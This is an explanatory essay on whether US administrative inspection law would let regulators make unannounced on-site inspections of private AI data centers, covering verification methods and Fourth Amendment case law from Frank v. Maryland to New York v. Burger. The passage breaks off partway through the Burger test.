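# Administrative Inspection Law and On-Site Access to Private Data Centers

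## What an inspection of a data center is, and the two legal questions it raises

An administrative inspection is an official visit to check compliance with a regulatory law. A police search, by contrast, looks for evidence of a suspected crime. Fire marshals, food inspectors and workplace-safety officers carry out inspections across the United States every working day, mostly at businesses not suspected of wrongdoing, and many statutes, license terms and court decisions govern when they may enter. Recent proposals would extend such inspections to data centers, which house the computers on which developers train and run advanced AI. Most detailed plans for policing limits on AI include on-site visits. Whether the law could make private companies admit inspectors at short notice (hours or at most a few days) depends largely on what the inspectors would do there.

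### The building and the companies in it

An AI data center is a group of large sheds full of computers, with a heavy electricity supply and extensive cooling machinery outside. The computers contain AI chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which do the calculations for training and running models. Technicians mount the computers in racks, which are cabinets a little over two meters tall. The standard Nvidia rack holds 72 GPUs and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a guide by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Fans cannot remove that much heat, so liquid runs through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to water. Chillers outside then release the heat into the air. Power comes from the grid, from gas turbines on the site or from both, with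 diesel generators in reserve. The plans for one site serving the AI developer Anthropic list 238 of these generators. The Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, built for the developer OpenAI, covers 875 acres and at its planned size would need about as much electricity as Seattle. The record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

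A working data center also produces records about itself. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that cloud companies already record the hardware allocated to each customer, the chip-hours consumed, the power drawn, and the network traffic for billing and maintenance. These logs show how hard the chips worked, but what the chips computed has to be inferred. Ansari reports that software classifiers have identified AI training from such signals with 95 percent accuracy on cooperative systems, but nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against a company that disguises its work.

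Several companies may be involved in one data center. These can include a landowner and an operator, which runs the building and may or may not own the computers in it. A tenant rents space from the operator and brings its own machines. A cloud provider sells computing time to cloud customers, who never see the hardware. An AI developer may be one of those customers, or it may own everything, including the land. At Abilene, Crusoe develops the campus, Oracle rents it and sells the computing, and OpenAI uses it. Epoch AI concedes that outsiders often cannot tell who is using the computers in a finished building.

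Technical writers tend not to distinguish between these parties. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose a compute registry, an official record of who holds large numbers of AI chips and where the chips are. They place the duty to register on "AI chip owners / data center operators", but legislators drafting a statute would have to choose between the two. A power to enter the operator's building does not settle whether an inspector may open a tenant's locked cage. The question of access to customers' data is harder still, and Lu, in *Compute Monitoring*, argues that making compute providers hand over users' data may be an unconstitutional search.

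### What inspectors would do

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) gives the most practical account of a visit. Its procedure was written for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces export controls, to use on American chips in foreign data centers, but it does not depend on the country. The company first sends an inventory with serial numbers, a map of the racks, shipping records and the names of the staff who will meet the inspectors. During the visit, inspectors count the chips and compare the serial numbers of a random sample with those on file. They probe the machines to check that they run and examine the labels for tampering. They also take photographs stamped with time and place, and afterwards write up any discrepancies.

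Inspectors can check even an enormous hall by sampling. If a fraction *f* of the registered chips is missing and inspectors look for *n* registered chips chosen at random, the chance of discovering that at least one is missing is about 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With one chip in a hundred missing, 300 checks give a chance of roughly 95 percent, and the figure hardly changes whether the hall should hold 20,000 chips or 200,000. The inspectors must pick the sample from the registry themselves. To find chips that the company never declared, they have to choose machines on the floor and look up their chips in the registry.

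Other inspection tasks cover the time between visits. Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors install cameras trained on the chips, so that nobody removes or swaps them. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) adds reading the activity logs that the chips keep. It also points to the numbered seals that the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, puts on nuclear material to reveal tampering.

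Inspectors could also compare the electricity a site uses with what its declared chips should need, but this check is imprecise. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips need about 130 megawatts, or 1.3 kilowatts each. Epoch AI, estimating the power needs of all AI chips sold, multiplies each chip's rated power by 2.5 to cover servers, networking and cooling, which gives 1.75 kilowatts for a 700-watt H100. At that rate, 130 megawatts would supply about 74,000 chips. Because the two estimates differ by about 26,000 chips, a meter reading can prompt inspectors to count the chips but can hardly replace the count.

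### Why the paperwork is not enough

Most of what inspectors would read is already on file somewhere, and an agency could ask for copies. But those records describe what a company says it has, or once had. In November 2026, Bloomberg traced a rack of restricted Nvidia servers in China back to the manufacturer Gigabyte (Bonifacic, *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center*, 2026). Gigabyte said it had sent the server to Malaysia (TechSpot, *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped*, 2026). That may well be true, but anyone relying on the shipping papers would have put the machine in the wrong country.

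Government files have the same weakness. Avellar and Grunewald point out that BIS's license and export records add up past shipments but do not show what is in a building today. Reports of computing use are no more reliable. Ansari found that the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States (under an executive order since revoked) had all relied on companies' own figures and had no independent technical means of checking them.

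On-site visits can also fail. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 US indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the scheme used dummy servers, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, to stand in for machines already smuggled to China, and that one defendant posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm during an inspection. If the allegations are right, an inspector who only counted boxes and stickers would have found nothing wrong. The allegations are also the best argument for giving short notice of a visit, since fake servers take time to make and install.

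Some substitutes for a visit look promising. Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspection as established and highly effective, but also invasive and costly, and would save it for high-risk cases. Live video is cheaper but easier to fake. Avellar and Grunewald give two untried methods the same top rating for effectiveness as on-site inspection. One requires the owner to ship randomly chosen chips to a US office within 24 to 48 hours. The other measures how long a chip takes to answer a signal from a server at a known location, which shows the chip's maximum distance from the server without anyone entering the data center. This second method may eventually make many visits unnecessary when the only question is where a declared chip is, but it cannot find chips that nobody has enrolled or detect a broken seal.

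*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) gives periodic data-center inspections its highest grade for readiness, which means that there are no technological hurdles. Ansari calls inspection "currently deployable" but labor-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) sets out four "AI Assurance Levels" for checks on leading AI companies. At the lowest level, auditors spend a few weeks on one system and rely largely on what the company tells them. At the highest, AAL-4, several independent teams inspect physical facilities at short notice, interview staff, and even destroy samples of hardware to look for tampering, so that they would catch even a determined and well-funded cheat. The paper calls this level "infeasible today" and says it might arrive in late 2027 if serious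 investment starts soon, at a cost of several million dollars a year per company.

The estimates are consistent if the visit is considered separately from the certainty it is supposed to provide. Sending people to a building at short notice requires no new technology. AAL-4 also requires tamper-evident records of everything the chips have done, and the technology for that is immature. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) reach a similar view in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They expect that monitoring built into chips or attached to them will probably remain possible to evade until much more research is done, while interviews and whistleblower programs could start with little preparation. An inspector in 2026 can establish with fair confidence what hardware is in the room, but would find it much harder to establish what that hardware was doing last month.

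An inspection also doesn't help with a building that nobody knows about. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that seven include on-site inspectors and six include challenge inspections, which one party can demand on suspicion. It identifies hidden capacity as the weak point, because satellites reliably detect sites above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Hidden capacity is less of a problem for private data centers in the United States than between rival states, because builders need permits and grid connections, but a law that relied on companies to register themselves would have the same gap for small sites.

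### Neighboring procedures

Four other procedures resemble an inspection, and the law treats each differently. An audit, as Brundage and colleagues use the word, is a check by independent outside experts on a company's claims about safety and security. It usually rests on a contract, so the company has agreed to it and had a say in the terms. A subpoena is an official order to produce documents or give testimony. Nobody enters the building; the recipient gathers the documents and can normally contest the order in court before paying any penalty. A subpoena is often easier to get and defend than an inspection, but it yields only documents or testimony.

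In a criminal search, police or federal agents look for evidence of a particular offense, ordinarily with a judge's warrant. If refused entry, they may force the door, and they may take servers away. A software evaluation of a model does not require entry. Testers give the model questions and tasks, often over a network, and study what it does. They may learn that it can help write a cyberattack, but they will not learn of a second model that the company has not disclosed. Brundage and colleagues list undisclosed systems and training runs among the things their lowest level of audit cannot detect.

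### Statutory power and constitutional permission

Koopmanschap and Barten explicitly exclude legal frictions from their analysis, and Scher and Thiergart assume strong political will. The engineering literature therefore shows that inspections could work if someone had the legal right to conduct them. In the United States, that right has two parts, and an official needs both to enter.

One legal question is whether the official has statutory power, meaning that a legislature has authorized them to enter this kind of building for this purpose. Federal agencies have only the powers that Congress gives them, and the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how they operate, forbids them to carry out an inspection "except as authorized by law". Without a statute, an official may ask to enter, but the operator may refuse. The statute's wording also matters, because a power to "inspect"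 does not obviously include leaving a camera on the wall for a year or taking a chip away to cut it open. Some existing laws already cover parts of a data center, and bills before Congress would go further.

The other question, constitutional permission, is whether the Constitution allows the official to use that power in this way. An official can have the power without the permission. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a provision of a Los Angeles ordinance that expressly let police inspect hotels' guest registers without advance notice. An owner who refused risked six months in jail and a $1,000 fine. Justia's *Searches and Inspections in Noncriminal Cases* explains that the provision was defective because owners had no chance to put the demand before a neutral decision-maker before facing punishment.

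The Fourth Amendment to the U.S. Constitution, ratified in 1791, protects the right of the people "to be secure in their persons, houses, papers ..." against "unreasonable searches and seizures". It also limits warrants, which are judges' orders authorizing a search or seizure. A judge may issue one only "upon probable cause", backed by a sworn statement, and the warrant must particularly describe the place to be searched and what the officers may seize. The amendment does not expressly require a warrant for every search, but the Supreme Court presumes that one is needed. In its *Patel* opinion, reproduced by FindLaw, the Court wrote that searches without a judge's prior approval are "per se unreasonable", with only a few exceptions.

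An official act is a search if it meets either of two tests. Under *Katz v. United States* (1967), a case about a listening device on a public phone booth, an act is a search if it intrudes on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. Under *United States v. Jones* (2012), an act is also a search if officials physically trespass on protected property to gather information. Looking from outside may meet neither test. When Dow Chemical refused environmental officials a second visit to a plant in Michigan, the officials hired an aerial photographer, and in 1986 the Supreme Court held that taking the photographs was not a search. Satellite pictures of a data center's chillers are probably not a search either. Walking through a locked server hall reading serial numbers is a search under either test, and taking a chip away is a seizure.

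The Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes, though less strongly. Its text mentions "houses" and not warehouses, but in *See v. City of Seattle* (1967) the Court sided with a man who had refused to let a fire inspector into his locked commercial warehouse without a warrant. The Amendment does not restrain a purely private auditor, but the government cannot avoid it merely by sending someone else to inspect. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Court applied it to drug tests that private railroads carried out under federal rules. The accredited auditors whom Avellar and Grunewald would send in place of BIS could also fall under it if the law compelled American companies to admit them.

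Routine inspections cannot meet the criminal standard of probable cause, which requires a fair probability, on the known facts, that evidence of a crime will be found in the place to be searched. When a data center is selected by a random schedule, inspectors have no such facts about it. If the criminal standard applied, any owner could block a routine inspection by objecting. The Supreme Court avoided this result in 1967 by approving a different kind of warrant, the administrative warrant, which a judge can issue without any suspicion about the particular site.

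## Administrative warrants and review before compliance

The Supreme Court ruled in 1959 that a housing inspector needed no warrant, eight years before it approved the administrative warrant. The case began when a resident of Reisterstown Road in Baltimore complained of rats in her basement, and a city health inspector went around the nearby houses looking for the source. He found about half a ton of rodent droppings mixed with straw and trash behind the house of a man named Frank. Frank refused to let him into the basement without a warrant, and a court fined Frank $20, the same amount Baltimore had set for such refusals in 1801.

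In *Frank v. Maryland* (1959), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the fine 5–4. Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote that the historic struggle over searches concerned officials looking for evidence to use in prosecutions. He reasoned that the Baltimore inspector only wanted to find out whether the owner had something to clean up, so the visit touched "at most upon the periphery" of what the Constitution protects. He also noted that the city's rule required inspectors to have grounds for suspicion and to come in the daytime, and did not let them force the door.

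Justice William Douglas, dissenting, thought it absurd to give a suspected criminal more protection against entry into the home than a person suspected of nothing. He suggested that a judge could require a warrant for a health inspection but accept a different kind of proof, and that the time since the last inspection might sometimes be enough. Warrants would not overwhelm the inspectors, because few people refused inspections. Baltimore carried out 36,119 inspections in 1958, and its health commissioner estimated that the city prosecuted about one person a year for refusing.

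### How probable cause came to attach to a program

In *Camara v. Municipal Court*, decided in June 1967, the U.S. Supreme Court reversed its earlier position and held, six to three, that San Francisco could not punish a tenant for refusing to admit inspectors without a warrant. During a routine annual inspection of an apartment building, the manager told an inspector that the tenant, Camara, was living in the back of his ground-floor premises, which the building's permit did not allow. Camara turned inspectors away three times because they had no warrant, and the city charged him with a crime that carried up to six months in jail.

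Justice Byron White's opinion rejected the idea that inspections raise only minor Fourth Amendment concerns, because cities enforced their housing codes through the criminal courts and refusing an inspector was itself a crime. His main concern, though, was that an occupant cannot tell whether enforcing the code requires inspecting this building, how far the inspector may go, or whether the inspector has any authority to be there. A judge could settle these questions beforehand without second-guessing the city's decision to inspect the neighborhood. Without a warrant, the occupant could test the demand only by refusing it and risking a conviction.

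Camara also argued that a judge should issue a warrant only if the inspector had reason to believe that the particular premises violated the code. White disagreed, and his reasoning is the foundation of American inspection law.

White treats probable cause as a test of whether a search is reasonable, and reasonableness depends on what the government is trying to achieve. If police are trying to recover stolen goods, searching every home in the city would be out of all proportion to that aim, so they need grounds for thinking that the goods are in a particular home. A housing department aims to make every building safe. Faulty wiring is not visible from the street, and the occupant may not know about it. White found unanimous agreement among specialists that only periodic inspection of all buildings would work. Inspectors could not run such a program if they had to show suspicion about each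 building, because a city chooses an area to inspect based on what it knows about the area as a whole.

White then weighed that need against the intrusion. He thought the intrusion fairly limited because the inspections were impersonal and did not aim to uncover crime, and he noted that courts and the public had long accepted them. He concluded that the balance favored the program, and that if inspecting the whole area is reasonable, there is probable cause for a warrant to inspect any building in it that meets the program's "reasonable legislative or administrative standards." Those standards might depend on the time since the last inspection, the type of building or the condition of the neighborhood.

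Under this test, the judge still decides whether the inspection program is reasonable and whether it covers the building, based on evidence about the program.

*See v. City of Seattle* (1967), decided by the U.S. Supreme Court on the same day, extended the rule to the parts of business premises that are closed to the public. Justice White compared inspections to subpoenas, which must specify the documents wanted and which a company can contest before it suffers any penalty. He reasoned that officials should not face fewer limits when they enter and look around than when they subpoena documents.

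The two opinions differ on when inspectors should seek a warrant. For homes, White expected them to seek one only after a refusal, unless there had been a complaint or they had some other good reason to enter at once. For businesses, he left the timing open in a footnote, because surprise "may often be a crucial aspect" of inspecting them. Eleven years later, the federal government argued that the need for surprise was a reason not to require warrants at all.

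### Surprise and the ex parte warrant

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 gave federal inspectors a right to enter almost any workplace "without delay" and did not mention warrants. On September 11, 1975, an inspector from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the agency that enforces the act, came to Barlow's, Inc., an electrical and plumbing firm in Pocatello, Idaho. Bill Barlow, the firm's president, asked whether anyone had complained. No one had, and the firm had come up in the agency's selection process. Barlow asked for a warrant. The inspector had none, so Barlow kept him out of the employees' area. OSHA obtained a court order at the end of December, but Barlow still refused entry and sued.

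The government argued before the Supreme Court that warrants would ruin surprise inspections. An employer can put a guard back on a machine or clear a blocked exit while the inspector is away getting a warrant, although a structural defect would remain. The government conceded that ex parte warrants, which a judge issues at the government's request without telling the owner, might preserve surprise, but said that obtaining them routinely would strain both the agency and the courts.

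Justice White, writing for a 5–3 majority in *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), rejected the argument that requiring warrants would undermine OSHA inspections. He predicted that most businesses would consent, and noted that the government had shown no widespread pattern of refusals. OSHA's regulation already required inspectors who were refused entry to leave and report to their superiors, who could then go to court. The agency had chosen a form of court order that gave the owner notice, although the statute did not require notice. White saw no reason why an inspector could not get an ex parte warrant after a refusal and return unannounced. The Court declared the act unconstitutional insofar as it authorized inspections without a warrant or its equivalent.

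That reply only partly answers the objection. After an inspector's first visit, the owner knows that someone is interested, and an ex parte warrant conceals only when the inspector will return. Surprise is complete only if the inspector already has the warrant on the first visit. Justice John Paul Stevens made much the same point in dissent: if refusals became common, officials might have to get a warrant before every visit, and the Court's prediction of a light burden would prove wrong. But Stevens was objecting to that burden. He did not doubt that an advance warrant would preserve surprise, and White's opinion treats the ex parte warrant as a lawful way to preserve it.

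White also wrote that an agency's application to the judge should show that it chose the business under "a general administrative plan" based on neutral sources, such as the number of workers in each industry in an area and how often the agency wants to inspect. Such a neutral inspection plan sets written criteria in advance so that the inspector in the field does not choose the target. OSHA's application in Barlow's case was inadequate because the agency asserted that the visit was part of an inspection program, but did not describe the program or give any facts to show why Barlow's firm came within it.

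### How workplace inspectors get in

OSHA's practice follows this scheme. The government told the Court that in the 1970s OSHA chose workplaces for general inspections by their industry's accident record and the number of employees exposed to danger. If an employee complaint gives reasonable grounds to believe that there is a violation, the agency can instead ask for a warrant on that evidence, without a plan.

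The inspector normally arrives without warning, shows credentials, explains the purpose of the visit and asks to come in. HSI's *Q & A*, a training company's guide, quotes OSHA's manual as stating that an employer "may refuse entry without such a warrant". Under the regulation that the Court examined in 1978, the inspector then stops, or continues only with the parts of the inspection that the employer has not objected to, tries to learn the reason for the refusal, and reports it to the area director. The area director consults the agency's lawyers, who can apply for a warrant.

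After the decision, OSHA changed its rules to make fuller use of ex parte warrants. In a notice in the *Federal Register*, the government's official gazette, OSHA (1980) relied on White's remark that the agency could adopt a regulation expressly providing for them. The regulation now makes an ex parte warrant the preferred form of court process. It also directs officials to seek process before the first visit where circumstances make that "desirable or necessary". The text reproduced by FindLaw includes as examples an employer whose past conduct shows that it will not allow an inspection without a warrant, and a workplace so far from the local office that a wasted trip would be expensive. Neither example requires suspicion that the workplace is unsafe.

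The warrant shows the owner which premises the inspectors can enter and what they have come to see, and they are not supposed to go beyond it. White thought these limits especially important for documents. In its regulation, OSHA claimed a right to look at any records "directly related to the purpose of the inspection", and the Court rejected the agency's view that inspectors could do this without a warrant. OSHA can also subpoena records. According to its *Field Operations Manual*, an area director or regional administrator can sign a subpoena whenever the agency needs records or testimony to complete an inspection.

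An employer commits no offense by turning away an inspector who has no warrant, but one who defies a warrant risks being held in contempt of court and fined or jailed. The act also makes it a crime to give advance notice of an inspection without the agency's permission. The penalty is up to six months in prison and, under the act's own terms, a fine of up to $1,000. The offense covers officials as well as outsiders who learn of the inspection.

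### Review before punishment

Barlow could insist on a warrant, but many laws require immediate access to records and penalize anyone who refuses. One was the Los Angeles hotel ordinance, which required hotels to record each guest's name, address, vehicle, room, rate and method of payment, and to keep the record at or near the front desk for 90 days. A group of motel operators and a lodging association sued the city in 2003, challenging the inspection provision as a whole rather than any particular inspection.

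In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the motels by five votes to four. Justice Sonia Sotomayor was willing to assume that the checks served a regulatory purpose, which was to make sure hotels kept proper registers. Even so, the ordinance failed because it lacked precompliance review, the chance to get a neutral ruling before any punishment. Police could immediately arrest an owner who refused. Sotomayor pointed out that even if police searched a hotel ten times a day for three months and found no violations, the owner could refuse the next search only at the risk of arrest.

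The required review is modest. An officer can fill in a subpoena, usually a simple form, without any reason to suspect a violation. No review is needed if the owner hands over the register. An owner who objects can ask a neutral decision-maker to cancel the subpoena. This can be a court or an administrative law judge, who hears disputes inside an agency. The grounds for cancellation are narrow, and Sotomayor expected few challenges.

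Sotomayor also wrote that an officer who reasonably suspects the owner will tamper with the register may guard it until the hearing, which "ought not take long". She compared this with earlier cases in which police could hold a mobile phone, but not search it, while they applied for a warrant. Guarding the register preserves the evidence without letting the officer read it. Because the power requires a reasonable suspicion of tampering, an agency could not use it routinely at every site.

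Precompliance review can take place without the owner's participation. Sotomayor wrote that police could still compel a hotel to produce its register with an administrative warrant, "including one that was issued ex parte", meaning that a judge had ruled on the demand without hearing from the hotel. An agency that wants to inspect without warning can therefore satisfy the rule by going to a judge first. If it uses a subpoena instead, the owner may contest it.

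Review before compliance can take months. In 2025 Homeland Security Investigations, an arm of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), subpoenaed Delaware's labor department for documents about several businesses. The department refused, and the government went to court. A judge ordered the department to comply on April 13, 2026, according to *Court Orders Delaware Department of Labor to Comply* (2026), from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Delaware. The government had waited more than three months for documents that an inspector with a warrant might have read in an afternoon.

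Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting, thought it entirely reasonable for police to take a quick look at a guest register without a warrant or review before compliance, and he doubted that the Court's alternatives would work in a city with about 2,000 motels. Scalia and the city also argued that hotels are among the few closely regulated industries in which a statute may allow inspection without a warrant, but the majority disagreed.

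### Consent, emergencies and the search for crime

Officials need no warrant if someone with the right to admit them agrees, and most inspections happen this way. In San Francisco, occupants refused entry fewer than ten times in the year to June 1966, when refusal was a crime. More people refuse when there is no penalty. Justice Tom Clark, dissenting from both 1967 decisions, cited a voluntary program of home inspections in Portland, Oregon, where about one in six occupants found at home (2,540 of 16,171) turned inspectors away. A business that expects to deal with the same agency for years has more reason to cooperate than a householder does.

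Consent must also come from someone entitled to give it. In *Camara*, the building's manager had let the inspectors into the common areas, but the city did not argue that this allowed them into the tenant's rooms. Similarly, White wrote in the Barlow's case that workers may report what they see to the government, but an employer does not open the workplace to inspectors merely by letting workers into it.

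Officials may also enter without a warrant in an emergency. White's examples in 1967 came from older cases on the seizure of spoiled food, compulsory smallpox vaccination, quarantine and the destruction of cattle with tuberculosis. In each case, delay could have let a disease spread or harmful food reach the public. A routine inspection can hardly qualify, because it can usually wait. An agency that has scheduled an inspection for next month would find it hard to argue that it has no time to get a warrant.

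The limit on purpose is the hardest to apply. Judges accept weaker grounds for an inspection warrant because the inspection is not meant to find evidence of crime, so officials may not use one to avoid the stricter rules for criminal searches. But many regulatory laws carry criminal penalties, so the same visit can both check compliance and produce evidence for a prosecution.

A federal magistrate judge in Texas, Andrew Edison, faced this problem in *In re Sealed Search Warrant Application* (2025), a ruling of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas. ICE wanted an administrative warrant to enter a private business, including its locked rooms, and look for people who were in the country unlawfully. It also wanted to investigate whether the business made a practice of hiring unauthorized workers. (ICE's own "administrative warrants" are something else. As Buchanan explains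 in *Understanding ICE Warrants*, an ICE officer signs them, and they give no right to enter the non-public parts of a workplace without consent.)

Edison refused to issue the warrant on May 27, 2025. He called the search "inherently criminal" because the owner could face criminal penalties. He held that officials who want to search for and seize a person must use the criminal procedure rule written for that purpose. He also found the warrant far too broad. ICE had identified particular employees whose papers did not match their identities, and it might have had enough evidence for an ordinary criminal warrant. Instead, it asked to search the whole business for anyone its agents might think was there unlawfully.

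The government had relied on *Blackie's House of Beef v. Castillo* (1981), in which the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., decided a restaurant's challenge to two immigration searches. The court ruled for the restaurant on one search and for the government on the other, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Blackie's House of Beef v. Castillo*. Officials had obtained the warrant that the court rejected under the rule for criminal cases. For the warrant it upheld, the court required only that it be specific and reliable enough to prevent "unbridled discretion", a phrase that Inside Privacy, a law-firm blog, quotes from the opinion.

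Edison distinguished the case because the law had since changed. In 1981 employers faced no penalty for knowingly hiring unauthorized workers, so the appeals court could say the search was not like a criminal investigation. Congress introduced civil and criminal penalties in 1986. Edison also thought the older decision was wrong when it was made.

His first reason goes too far if it means that the mere possibility of criminal penalties rules out an administrative warrant. In 1967 the Court approved program warrants even though, as White stressed, San Francisco enforced its housing code with criminal penalties. The workplace-safety act also makes it a crime for an employer to cause a worker's death by willfully breaking a safety standard. The ruling is much easier to defend on its facts, since ICE openly sought the warrant to investigate a crime, and the warrant would have let agents seize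 people. The ruling is less of a threat to a regulator with an ordinary inspection schedule than the phrase "inherently criminal" might suggest.

The ruling also does not bind other courts, and Edison noted that the government could apply again. The government then submitted a nearly identical application to another judge, who sent it back to Edison, and he refused it on June 9. Buchanan thinks it is unclear whether ICE will keep seeking such warrants.

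### The resemblance to general warrants

Edison compared ICE's proposal to a general warrant, the abuse that did most to bring about the Fourth Amendment. British officials in the eighteenth century used general warrants to search for people who had written hostile pamphlets. Customs officers in the American colonies used similar papers, called writs of assistance, to look for smuggled goods wherever they chose. The Boston lawyer James Otis complained in 1761 that such a writ put "the liberty of every man in the hands of every petty officer".

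Some judges have objected that administrative warrants in general, which an agency can get for any building on its list, look like the kind of warrant the Fourth Amendment was written to forbid. Frankfurter warned in 1959 against a "synthetic search warrant," arguing that if the Constitution requires a warrant, judges cannot relax the conditions for issuing one. Clark predicted in 1967 that officials would print "boxcar warrants" in pads of a thousand, with a space for the street number, and that judges would routinely sign them. Stevens argued in 1978 that the judge would decide only whether the inspection departed from the agency's schedule.

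White answered that this is worth deciding. A general warrant let the officer choose whom to search, whereas a program warrant names one building and requires the agency to show that it chose that building using criteria fixed in advance. An inspector who wants to harass a particular business must first satisfy those criteria. Stevens replied that OSHA's existing rules, which already required the agency to go to court when a business refused entry, would deter a dishonest inspector just as well, because he would have to report the refusal to his superiors and then mislead a court. But the agency could have changed those rules itself.

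The critics are right that an administrative warrant gives an owner almost no protection against being inspected. It does protect the owner against being singled out, but how well depends on the quality of the inspection plan and the judge's willingness to read it. In Barlow's case, a court had signed an order stating that the inspection was part of a program, although OSHA had told the court nothing about the program.

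Even so, Frankfurter, Clark and Stevens wanted to drop the warrant and ask only whether the inspection was reasonable, rather than require inspectors to produce evidence against each building. Their approach would have left businesses with less protection than the system they criticized. Stevens would have deferred to Congress wherever it confined inspections to places where the danger was likely. The Court had already upheld laws allowing warrantless inspections of liquor and gun dealers, and Stevens saw no good reason to treat workplace safety differently. White's majority kept those cases as an exception for businesses whose owners had chosen to enter a field the government already supervised closely.

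## The exception for closely regulated industries

A closely regulated industry is one whose owners have so little expectation of privacy from inspectors that a statute may allow inspection without a warrant or precompliance review. By 2015 the Supreme Court had accepted only four such industries: liquor, guns, mining and automobile junkyards. It gave a somewhat different reason each time, and judges still disagree about which reasons matter.

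### Liquor and guns

In *Colonnade Catering Corp. v. United States* (1970), federal inspectors broke into a locked storeroom belonging to a caterer with a federal liquor license and seized illegal liquor. They had neither a warrant nor permission. The Supreme Court cited its 1886 observation that the Congress that proposed the Fourth Amendment had also passed a law, in 1789, that let officials seize goods to enforce customs duties, so its members could hardly have thought such seizures unreasonable. Given this long record of government control, the Court held that Congress could design inspection powers over liquor "as it deems necessary to meet the evils at hand".

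The caterer still won, because the Court concluded that Congress had chosen to make refusing entry to an inspector a crime instead of allowing forced entry. Inspectors could demand entry without a warrant, but they could not break the lock if the owner refused.

Inspections of gun dealers had much less historical support. In the Supreme Court case *United States v. Biswell* (1972), a city policeman and a Treasury agent visited a pawnshop whose owner was federally licensed to sell sporting weapons. The agent checked the books and asked to see a locked gun storeroom. The owner asked whether the agent had a warrant. The agent did not, but he gave the owner a copy of the section of the Gun Control Act of 1968 that authorized inspections during business hours. "Well, that's what it says so I guess it's okay," the owner said, and unlocked the door. The agent found two sawed-off rifles that the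 license did not cover.

Justice White, who had also written the 1967 warrant decisions, admitted that federal control of guns was "not as deeply rooted in history" as control of liquor. He relied instead on the urgency of preventing violent crime and the difficulty of catching violations. Faulty wiring will still be there when a building inspector returns with a warrant, but guns are easier to move, so White thought that "unannounced, even frequent, inspections" were essential. He also reasoned that a dealer who accepts a license knows that inspectors will come, and that the government sends licensees an updated compilation of the rules every year, including the limits of the inspector's authority. The pawnbroker's grudging consent did not matter, because the statute made the search lawful whether he agreed or not.

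White added that a warrant would give the dealer negligible protection if inspectors were to keep the flexibility they needed. This is hard to reconcile with his opinion in Barlow's case six years later, where he insisted that a warrant did protect employers. He dealt with the conflict by treating liquor and guns as special cases with "a long tradition of close government supervision". This made history the main justification again, although White had upheld the gun law largely without relying on it.

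### Mines

Under the Federal Mine Safety and Health Act of 1977, inspectors must visit every underground mine at least four times a year and every surface mine at least twice. They must visit mines that give off explosive gases at irregular intervals of 5, 10 or 15 days. Inspectors must also return to check that owners have corrected earlier violations, and must come at once if a miner reports an imminent danger. The act forbids advance notice of inspections.

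In July 1978 an inspector went to the quarries of the Waukesha Lime and Stone Company in Wisconsin to check whether the company had corrected 25 violations. After about an hour the company's president, Douglas Dewey, told him to stop until he had a warrant. The inspector issued a citation, an administrative law judge upheld a $1,000 civil penalty, and the government sued to prevent further refusals. A federal trial judge sided with Dewey, reasoning that Congress had regulated quarries only since 1966 and that this was not a long tradition of regulation.

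The Supreme Court's *Donovan, Secretary of Labor v. Dewey et al* (1981) reversed that ruling, with one justice dissenting. Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote that how long an industry had been regulated was often important but did not alone determine whether inspectors needed a warrant. The test was whether regulation was so pervasive and regular that an owner "cannot help but be aware" that inspectors will come periodically for specific purposes. If the length of regulation were decisive, he argued, Congress could never authorize warrantless inspections of a new industry, even one as hazardous as nuclear power.

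Marshall then looked for features of the act that could substitute for a warrant. Because the act set a minimum number of visits, inspectors did not decide whether a mine belonged in the program. Owners could learn from the published safety standards what inspectors would look for. By contrast, the workplace-safety act in the Barlow's case had let officials decide where to go and how often.

The act also prohibited forced entry. If an owner refused, the government had to seek an injunction in federal court, where the owner could argue that the inspection exceeded the agency's powers or ask the judge to protect an unusual privacy interest. Marshall cited an earlier case in which a court had ordered inspectors to keep a mine's trade secrets confidential. An owner could therefore get a hearing before a judge even though the mine inspector needed no warrant, but risked a fine for refusing entry.

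### Junkyards and the Burger test

At about noon on November 17, 1982, five plainclothes officers from the New York police department's Auto Crimes Division entered Joseph Burger's junkyard in Brooklyn. They asked for his license and his "police book", the record of vehicles and parts that state law required him to keep. Burger had neither. The officers copied identification numbers from vehicles and parts, ran the numbers through a police computer, and arrested Burger after finding that some of the vehicles and parts were stolen.

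New York's highest court threw out the inspection law because it thought the law's real purpose was to help the police find stolen property. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three. Justice Harry Blackmun assembled the earlier decisions into the test that courts still use. A court first asks whether the industry is closely regulated. If it is, a warrantless inspection is reasonable only if the scheme meets three conditions:

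- A "substantial" government interest lies behind the regulation.
- Warrantless inspections are necessary to make the regulation work.
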